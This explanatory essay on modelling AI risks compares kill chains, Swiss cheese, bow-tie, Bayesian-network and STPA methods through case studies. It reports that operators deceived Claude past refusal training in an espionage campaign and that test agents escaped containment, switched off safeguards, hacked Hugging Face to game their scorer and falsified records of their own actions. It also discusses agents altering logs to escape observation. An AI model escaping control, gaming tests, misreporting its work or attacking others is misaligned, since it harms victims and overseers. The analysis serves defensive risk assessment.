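| 5. Collecting data | nearly all | approve what to copy out |
| 6. Documentation and handover | writes the records | apparently, pass the access to other teams |

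Anthropic estimates from the volume and speed of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Its two timed examples imply an even smaller human share, between 1% and 14% of the working time. In one, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes.

These shares don't measure how much the attack depended on people, because without the operators' approvals the system would have stopped at reconnaissance. But an approval that takes a few minutes hardly limits the number of attacks, so a defender can't count on the attackers running out of staff.

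Refusal training was the first safeguard to fail. The operators misled Claude about who they were, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Usage monitoring eventually worked when the sustained activity triggered an alert in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities.

Anthropic doesn't date the phases, so it is hard to say how well the monitoring worked. The alert may have come days or months after the first break-in. It came too late to prevent the handful of successful intrusions, and if the group had already passed its access to other teams, closing the Claude accounts wouldn't have removed the intruders from the victims' networks. The effect of the victims' own safeguards is also unknown, because Anthropic doesn't explain why the attacks on the other 25 or so organisations failed.

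Claude's errors also hindered the attackers. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. This hindrance doesn't belong in the analysis as a barrier, because nobody put it there and it will shrink as models become more accurate.

All of this comes from one company, Anthropic, which could see only what the attackers did through its own model. The company named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could check.

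### The attack on Hugging Face

The company that ran the agents, the victim and outside investigators have all given accounts of the second case. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, reports the findings of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations.

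The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through one specified flaw. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public. OpenAI had blocked the agents' direct access to the internet and meant to keep them apart from one another, but it let them install software from an internal package server. Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

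| Date in 2026 | Step | Safeguard | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents leave one another messages on the package server | separation of agents | absent on this server |
| May | Agents reach the internet through the server | network restrictions | defeated |
| June 26–27 | Agents gain control of the server and probe the network | security monitoring | ignored: staff investigated but let the test continue |
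| July 4–7 | The server fails under the agents' activity | monitoring and repair | worked in part: OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| July 8–9 | Agents start a new message board and reach the internet again | restrictions on the rebuilt server; outbound network controls | defeated |
| July 8–13 | Agents plan and carry out the attack | classifiers, standard instructions and review of risky actions | switched off |
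| July 11–12 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers and spread | Hugging Face's internal security | defeated |
| July 13 | Agents lose their access | Hugging Face's response | worked |
| July 19 | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | security monitoring | worked, but late |

About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seem to relate to the tests.

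The entry for June 27 is the most troubling, because it came two weeks before the break-in. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. "Ignored" is a harsh label for an alert that people investigated, but the attack continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

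A week later, OpenAI treated the failed server as a security fault. Staff closed the path the agents had used, removed the shared credentials and restarted the tests within two days. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had noticed the message board in May. So when OpenAI restarted the tests, it gave similar agents the same impossible tasks.

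The earlier failures had probably also made the agents better at this. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the path to the internet were open. Its later review found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one training run. A chain that starts on July 8 leaves out these earlier events, so the analyst should look for earlier signs of each step before deciding where the incident begins.

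The package server was a common cause of several failures. OpenAI relied on it to give agents software without giving them internet access, but the agents used it to communicate with each other, get around the network restrictions and pass on stolen credentials. The separation of agents and the network restrictions both depended on this server, so they weren't independent layers.

None of OpenAI's safeguards is known to have ended the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, though they suspect some outside process shut the agents down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's decisive alert came on July 19 and concerned its own systems. OpenAI began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, and in that time agents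 read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack only on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, reports that AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. The agents had spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which suggests that its weekend response had been too slow. The safeguards on commercial AI models couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so the models wouldn't help the company analyse the attack, while similar safeguards had been switched off for the attackers. The company had to use an open-weight model instead.

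The reports differ on the agents' goal. OpenAI describes an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly sought information about how the automatic scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that the scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed with answers they had worked out in the first few hours. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed the reason for the attack.

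Most of the entries about OpenAI's safeguards rely on OpenAI's own account, because Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess how well the safeguards worked. They spent six days at the company, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts, far too much to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The only falsifications found were small tests, but an analyst should still check such records against logs that the attacker couldn't reach, such as the victim's.

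### Did the test incidents have a common cause?

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and then got into an organisation's real systems. An outside firm had supplied the environment. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company had searched more than 141,000 test runs, so it found about one incident per 47,000 runs.

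The two companies' incidents seem to have had different causes, so no single repair would have prevented them all. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet and broke through a server to get one. Valverde (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, reports that a configuration error had left internet access open to Claude, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner. Staff would probably have caught Anthropic's error if they had tried to reach an outside address from the test environment before each test. OpenAI's environment could have passed the same check just before the attack, because it had no direct internet connection.

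A shared testing contractor could still be a common cause. If one firm builds test environments for several AI companies, a wrong setting in its template could expose all of them at once. The three Anthropic incidents may have shared such a cause, but the evidence doesn't extend it to the Hugging Face attack, where the agents got out through a server that OpenAI ran itself. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI has also described other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular, as separate from that attack. To tell whether any group of incidents had this kind of common cause, one would need to know which contractor built each environment, which setting was wrong, and who else was using it at the time.

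The evidence is better for a shared weakness in how the companies test. Both gave models hacking tasks and relied on the boundary of the test environment to contain the hacking, and both were late to notice that it had got out. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* dates the earliest of Anthropic's incidents to April, about three months before the company found them, and reports that two of the three victims hadn't noticed either. Reason would call these weaknesses latent conditions. Unlike a shared fault, they don't make the companies fail at the same time.

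### What an earlier chain would have caught

An ordinary intrusion chain fits the GTG-1002 espionage campaign well, since each phase has a counterpart in the Lockheed Martin steps or in the ransomware chain used for the cyber estimates. An analyst who had matched safeguards to those steps would have seen that refusal training works on one request at a time, while the signs of an espionage campaign are spread over thousands of requests. That is a reason to monitor whole accounts, which is how the group was eventually caught.

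The number of attempts would have been harder to estimate. Analysts often base it on the number of criminals and the hours each attack takes. A group that can do days of work in minutes can attack many more targets, so an estimate based on human labour would have been too low even if the probability for every step was correct.

The checklist of affordances and permissions by Stix and colleagues would probably have helped most with the Hugging Face attack. It would have listed the package server as something the agents could use, which would have led an analyst to ask what else they could do with it. The grid of steps and safeguards would have shown that, with the classifiers off, almost everything depended on containment. A good analyst would also have asked who had the authority to stop a test, and after which kinds of alert.

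The agents' goal would have been much harder to foresee. Few people would have written a chain in which agents attack an outside company to learn how their own test is scored. Failing to foresee it matters less for the early steps than for the later ones. Keeping agents off the internet helps whatever they would do there, but Hugging Face had no particular reason to prepare for an attack from OpenAI's test environment.

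An earlier chain would probably also have assumed that one agent has to complete every step. In July, one agent found the exposed credentials, another was the first to run code on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds used what those two had found. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has three steps and each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of completing any one of them. An agent working alone would succeed one time in a billion. If 1,200 agents try each step independently and share every success, the chance that at least one completes a given step is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 0.70, and the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.70³, or about 0.34. Copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things, so the real gain from using many agents would be smaller, but an estimate based on a single agent could still understate the group's chance of success by a factor of many thousands.

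### Hindsight and missing cases

Hindsight makes it easy to claim that a chain would have caught an attack. The table for the Hugging Face attack looks like a single sequence because it includes only the events that led to the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. Those that did spent much of their time on plans that came to nothing, such as replacing the programs they were supposed to attack. On June 27, the responders could not have known which of these activities would matter.

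To judge the staff's decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts they had received and how many of those had been harmless. If 99 in 100 were, letting the run continue was understandable, though perhaps still a bad choice, because pausing a test does much less harm than breaking into another company. OpenAI hasn't published these numbers.

The same caution applies to claims about new safeguards. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but OpenAI further developed its detection of this behaviour while investigating the attack, so the attack is a weak test of the monitoring. A better test would use incidents that the monitor's designers haven't seen, and many ordinary runs to measure false alarms.

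Analysts can reduce hindsight bias by writing the chain before an incident and keeping a dated copy. Afterwards, they can give someone who doesn't know the outcome only the information staff had at the time, and ask what that person would have done. They should also chart the routes the attackers tried and abandoned, because these show which safeguards held.

Missing cases are harder to correct for. Anthropic found its three incidents only because a competitor had disclosed one, and other companies may have incidents in their logs that nobody has looked for. Outside investigators also depend on companies to let them in. Wijk and colleagues write that they worried about discouraging companies from doing so, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

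Attacks that fail early seldom get a detailed report, which makes safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts. Refusal training stops 80 of them, monitoring stops 15 of the remaining 20, and five succeed. If only the five successes become public, readers may conclude that neither safeguard works, although refusal training stopped 80% of the attempts and monitoring stopped 75% of the rest.

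AI companies publish some of the misuse they catch. Malpedia, a catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels under the misuse report that Anthropic released in September 2026. But a collection of cases doesn't show how many attempts there were or how far each one got. In the example above, the company could report that there were 100 attempts, of which 20 got past refusal training and five also got past monitoring. Analysts could then calculate both safeguards' miss rates from real attacks, at least for the attempts the company knows about.

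## When a chain is the wrong model

A kill chain describes the GTG-1002 espionage campaign well, because the group wanted secrets and had to get into a network before it could copy them. Other AI risks have no attacker, no fixed order of events, or no single step whose failure would prevent the harm. An analyst who forces such a risk into a chain will put safeguards where they do little good. Three questions help to show whether a chain fits:

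- *Is there a goal?* A chain needs a definite end, such as the theft of a file. Usually somebody wants it to happen, but a malfunction can also end in a definite event.
- *Is there an order?* Each step should depend on the ones before it.
- *Does stopping one step stop the harm?* If the harm would still happen, only a little later or on a slightly smaller scale, the step isn't a link in a chain.

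The lack of a fixed order is the least serious problem. An attack tree still works if the attacker needs every step but can take them in any sequence. The most important question is whether stopping a step stops the harm, because the case for guarding that step depends on the answer.

### A weapons attack and a gradual loss of control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) rates six risks on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether one agent or several cause it, and whether the path to it is linear. On a non-linear path, feedback loops and cascades can turn small disturbances into large ones. Chin rates chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as intentional, single-agent and linear, and gradual loss of control as unintentional, multi-agent and non-linear.

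In Chin's scenario of gradual loss of control, AI systems become good at many kinds of work and employers use them in place of people. People who can no longer earn a living then lose control over their own lives. The table applies the three questions to three of Chin's risks: this scenario, a biological attack, and environmental harm from data centres.

| Question | Biological attack | Gradual loss of control | Emissions from data centres |
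|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a goal? | yes, the attacker wants to release a pathogen | no, employers want cheaper work | no, companies want computing power |
| Is there an order? | yes | only loosely, since many changes happen at once and reinforce one another | yes, but it repeats continuously |
| Does stopping one step stop the harm? | yes, on that route | no, if one employer keeps its staff, others still replace theirs | no, one data centre fewer means slightly less harm |
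| Chin's rating | linear | non-linear | linear |

The last column shows that a harm can follow a linear path and still not suit a kill chain. Chin notes that no single event triggers the environmental harm, which builds up over time. Useful measures therefore reduce the total harm, as cleaner electricity does.

Chin also draws a flowchart for gradual loss of control, so being able to draw one doesn't prove that a chain fits. That flowchart starts with AI that can do many jobs, something most people want. Chin concludes that much of the protection has to come later, in how society adopts AI and provides for people who lose their jobs.

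For comparison, Chin cites the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost almost $1 trillion of market value and recovered in less than half an hour. One large sell order set it off, and high-speed trading programs made it much worse by selling in response. Blocking that order might have prevented the crash that day, but another large order could have had the same effect on a market full of such programs.

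The ratings are one researcher's judgement. For gradual loss of control, Chin's summary table differs from the text on two of the seven dimensions, though not on linearity. A linear rating doesn't mean that anyone knows the steps. Chin rates a sudden AI takeover as linear, but observes that people who argue for this risk seldom explain how the catastrophe would physically happen, and takes the example pathway from a work of fiction. An analyst could draw that chain but would have little basis for assigning probabilities to it.

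### Attackers who skip and repeat steps

Even when there is an attacker with a goal, the attacker may not follow the chain's order. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) considered the kill chain but chose MITRE ATT&CK instead in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. ATT&CK is a public database of what attackers do, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. In 2023 it listed 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and more than 300 techniques for achieving them. The tactics have no fixed order, and an attacker may skip some and return to others.

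Ee and his co-authors objected that attackers don't always follow the kill chain, and that its steps are so broad that defenders find it hard to connect them to particular defences. They thought a chain could be "too simplistic" for the varied risks of advanced AI.

In the earlier attack tree, keeping the email assistant out of the confidential folder closed all six routes. But suppose an outsider's hidden instructions get the assistant to search old emails for a password. The attacker then uses it to sign in as the user and take the file directly. The folder restriction doesn't help because the assistant never opens the file.

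An analyst working through ATT&CK's tactics would reach "credential access" and ask whether the assistant could reveal a password. The database is also a good source of tests, because it records which techniques particular groups have used. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 325 companies in Britain, the United States and Australia, in which 81% used ATT&CK but only 57% of respondents found it helpful for spotting gaps in their security tools.

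An analyst who uses a list of techniques instead of a chain loses the connections between the parts. The list doesn't show which techniques an attacker needs, so it can't show where one safeguard would stop the attack or how likely the attack is to succeed. Defences against 250 of 300 techniques may be worth little if an attacker can succeed with the other 50. MITRE describes ATT&CK and the Lockheed Martin chain as complementary, and analysts combine them. The ransomware chain used earlier for the cyber estimate takes its step names from ATT&CK's tactics and puts them in order.

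The objection about skipped steps is therefore strong against a ready-made chain applied to every attack, but weaker against a chain that contains only the steps one route requires. The stolen password is then a new route, which the analyst adds to the tree.

Some of the 2023 report's reasoning is also out of date. Ee and colleagues observed that many attacks on AI models needed little preparation, often just one hostile input, but warned that this might change. The multi-stage attacks that Brodt and colleagues reviewed in 2026 suggest that this has changed.

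### Criticisms of the Swiss cheese model

Critics of the Swiss cheese model object that it is static. Reason wrote that the holes move, but the drawing shows only the moment when they line up. Safeguard's *pure reason*, an article about his work, calls the model a "static metaphor" that cannot capture how safety wears away over time. Reason once tried to show this wear by drawing a small mouse nibbling at one of the layers.

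AI safeguards often wear down in this way. If a monitor gives many false alarms, reviewers learn to dismiss alarms quickly, managers conclude that fewer reviewers are needed, and those who remain have less time for each alarm. A drawing of the result would show a hole in the monitoring layer, but not that the layer's own false alarms caused it.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, went further and called the model another version of the 1930s domino theory, in which an accident is a row of falling dominoes. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins replies in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (2023) that she confuses two meanings of "cause". A falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next, whereas a barrier's failure is necessary for the accident but not sufficient, because the next barrier normally still works.

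Hopkins seems right about this, but he concedes in a footnote that barriers often depend on one another and that the collapse of one sometimes does bring down the rest. He says this "is not the fault of the model". However, a reader who sees separate slices may well assume that they fail independently, and nothing in the picture corrects that.

Ee and colleagues describe a case in which this assumption would have been dangerous. In January 1961, an American B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two others ineffective, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Multiplying four separate failure rates would have made this outcome seem almost impossible.

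Larouzee and Le Coze defend Reason's model on historical grounds. They found that its critics address only the simplified drawing from 2000 and ignore his earlier versions. A 1995 version used double-headed arrows to show feedback between management, the workplace and the defences, although Reason soon abandoned it. They also consider the model systemic because it includes decisions by senior managers. These arguments defend Reason's thinking better than they defend the simplified drawing, which is the version most people know.

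Even regular users of the Swiss cheese model misread it. Larouzee and Le Coze cite a 2005 survey of health professionals who were comfortable with the model, in which only half understood that the arrow through the holes leads towards an accident and only 30% recognised an active error as one of the holes. Most saw that closing a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding another barrier as a way to do so.

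Reason defended the model by saying he never meant it to be scientific in the sense that an experiment could refute it, and that usefulness mattered more. That defence was called "the worst excuse possible" on the podcast of Provan and Rae, two safety researchers at Griffith University in Australia. For AI safeguards, how people use the model matters more than this argument. The model is a good reminder that every layer has weaknesses, but it gives no method for finding them or for working out how often they coincide.

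The 2025 International AI Safety Report said that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own, because it focuses on preventing accidents. If employers replace their staff with AI that works as intended, there is no accident for a layer to prevent. This is a reason to add other measures, such as support for people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't make layers less useful against accidents and attacks.

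### Bow ties: several causes and several consequences

A kill chain usually ends when the harm occurs, and a separate chain is needed for each kind of actor. The bow-tie diagrams mentioned earlier avoid both limits. For the email assistant, the event in the middle could be that a confidential file goes to an outsider:

```
CAUSES                                                 CONSEQUENCES

hostile email -- filter -- approval --+          +-- file lock -- a rival reads it
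                                      |          |
malfunction ------------- approval ---+-- FILE --+-- warning ---- customers lose money
                                      |   SENT   |
user's mistake ---------- approval ---+   OUT    +-- takedown --- it spreads online
```

The diagram combines causes that would otherwise need three chains, and it includes safeguards that act after the file has got out. For example, the file lock lets only people with a company account open the file, so an outsider who receives it can't read it, however it got out.

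The diagram can also mislead. Approval appears three times on the left, but each time it is the same person clicking a button, and if that person is tired, approval may fail on all three lines. A bow tie also needs a single event in the middle, and gradual loss of control may not have one.

### Bayesian networks: safeguards that depend on one another

A Bayesian network shows dependence that a bow-tie diagram leaves out. Its nodes stand for uncertain facts, and its arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. Suppose some attackers have studied the company's correspondence. They are better both at getting a hostile email past the filter and at making the outgoing message look routine to the user who has to approve it.

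```
          attacker knows the company
              |               |
              v               v
       filter misses     user approves
              |               |
              +-------+-------+
                      v
                file is sent out
```

| | Attacker knows the company | Attacker doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the filter misses | 0.8 | 0.05 |
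| Chance that the user approves | 0.9 | 0.2 |

If the attack needs nothing else, its chance of success is:

0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.152

Averaged over all attempts, the filter misses 20% and the user would approve 34%. Multiplying these averages gives 6.8%, less than half the correct figure.

A chain can give the right answer too. Users approve 76% of the messages that result from emails the filter missed, and 0.2 × 0.76 is also 0.152. Unlike the chain, the network shows why the figure is 76% and how it would change. If AI made it so easy to study a company that half of all attackers did so, the analyst would change one number in the network, and the attack's chance of success would rise to about 0.37. In a chain, the analyst would have to estimate both steps again. Investigators can also use the network to reason backwards from a leak. They would find a 95% chance that the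 attacker had studied the company, and so know where to look.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for deciding when an AI model's cyber risk has become intolerable, because they can combine benchmark scores, red-team results, incident reports and expert opinion, and can be updated as evidence arrives. Engineers have used the same technique to calculate how a small failure in one unit of an industrial plant could spread to others.

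Networks take considerable work to build and maintain. A node with two possible states and five two-state causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, unless the analyst simplifies. Jackson and colleagues warn that data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce and that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell products. Many networks also reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial success. The analyst has to keep revising the arrows as well as the numbers, because attackers may start doing things that the network has no node for.

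A standard Bayesian network also can't contain a loop. To model false alarms that lead to staff cuts, which lead to more missed alarms, it would need a separate copy of the nodes for each month. The network still depends on someone identifying the right steps. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking, among other things, whether its structure agrees with established kill chains.

### STPA: harm when no component fails

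All the methods so far are ways to find a safeguard that misses something or a step that succeeds. But a system can also do harm when every part works as its designers intended. Suppose the assistant follows its instructions and writes a message to a mailing list called "project team", with a confidential file attached. The user checks the message, which looks right, and approves it. The day before, an administrator had correctly added to the list an outside consultant who was supposed to receive only meeting times. The list delivers the message to all its members, so the consultant receives the file.

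Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, for problems like this. It treats safety as a matter of control, meaning that people and machines keep a process within safe limits. Applied to the assistant, it has four stages:

1. Name the loss to prevent and the conditions that could lead to it. Here the loss is that an outsider reads a confidential file.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The user controls the assistant by approving messages, and sees the text, the attachment and the name of the list.
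3. Ask when each control action would be unsafe. It may be dangerous to take it, to leave it out, to take it at the wrong time, or to continue it for too long. Approval is unsafe if the list includes an outsider.
4. Work out why somebody might take the unsafe action. The user believes the list contains only employees, and the approval screen doesn't show otherwise.

The remedy is to show any outside recipients on the approval screen and to check the list again just before sending. A more accurate filter wouldn't have helped, because the filter made no mistake.

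*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk and named after Leveson's book, applies her approach to loss of control. A controller, whether a person, a company or a government department, needs to observe what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and be able to act. The analyst asks how each of these abilities could weaken. A company observes its AI agents largely through logs, so an agent that alters its logs, or copies itself to a computer without logging, escapes observation. A regulator might have good information but too few staff to understand it, or lobbyists might put pressure on it.

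The essay treats loss of control as a process in which one breach makes the next easier. AI differs from most hazards because it can affect the people and institutions that are supposed to control it. If AI does more of a company's research, for instance, fewer employees can notice and report a problem. With less scrutiny, the company might then hand over even more of the research. A kill chain can describe one event in this process, such as an agent's escape from its test environment, but not how the controls weaken beforehand.

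STPA doesn't give probabilities, so it can't show whether a risk is above a limit or which of two remedies would reduce it more. Analysts also have to judge where to stop. The essay's diagram for AI includes company leaders, courts, insurers and the public, and the essay says that it still leaves out a huge amount of detail. An analyst could spend months on such a diagram and finish with hundreds of possible problems and no ranking.

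There is some evidence that the effort is worthwhile. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Unstructured analysis is a fairly weak comparison, since a careful attack tree is also structured. Mylius proposes using STPA to supplement current practices, such as capability thresholds and model evaluations, or to check what they cover. For the email assistant, this would mean first drawing the attack tree for outside attackers, then using STPA to look for leaks that can happen without an attacker.

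### Routes that nobody has listed

Any of these methods can miss a route to disaster, and an analyst can't calculate the risk from a route that nobody has thought of. Suppose the listed routes have a combined 2% chance of succeeding in a year, and the unlisted ones have a 1% chance. If new safeguards cut the risk from the listed routes by 90%, the analyst will report a risk of 0.2%, but the true figure will be about 1.2%, six times as high. Even perfect safeguards on every listed route would leave the 1% risk from the unlisted ones.

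A kill-chain estimate therefore covers only the risk from the routes on the list. If that risk is already too high, the analyst can conclude that the total is too high, but if it is low, unlisted routes may still make the total high. A company that uses the estimate to justify a release also needs reason to think the list is nearly complete.

Incident records can help a little in estimating how likely a new route is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a statistical method that estimates the chance of seeing something new from the number of things seen exactly once. If a company has recorded 20 incidents, and four of them used a route that no other incident used, the chance that the next incident will use a new route is about 4/20, or 20%. The reasoning is that each of those four would have been new if it had come last. The estimate assumes that future incidents resemble past ones, so it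 is of little use for predicting what a much more capable model might do. It also doesn't measure how harmful the new route would be.

It is better to include some safeguards that don't depend on knowing the route an attack will take. Removing an AI agent's internet access prevents many attacks that nobody has imagined, if the agent can't restore it. The file lock and tested backups limit the damage no matter how an attack began.

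Ee and colleagues make a similar recommendation for whole organisations, advising AI developers to begin with a list of essential functions, such as clear responsibility for risk and protection against dishonest staff, and to add threat-based methods later. These functions help against both known and unknown threats. But the approach makes it hard to decide what to do first, or to tell whether a particular threat is covered. A company that has protected itself against dishonest staff still needs to know whether a stranger could get the file by sending a hostile email.
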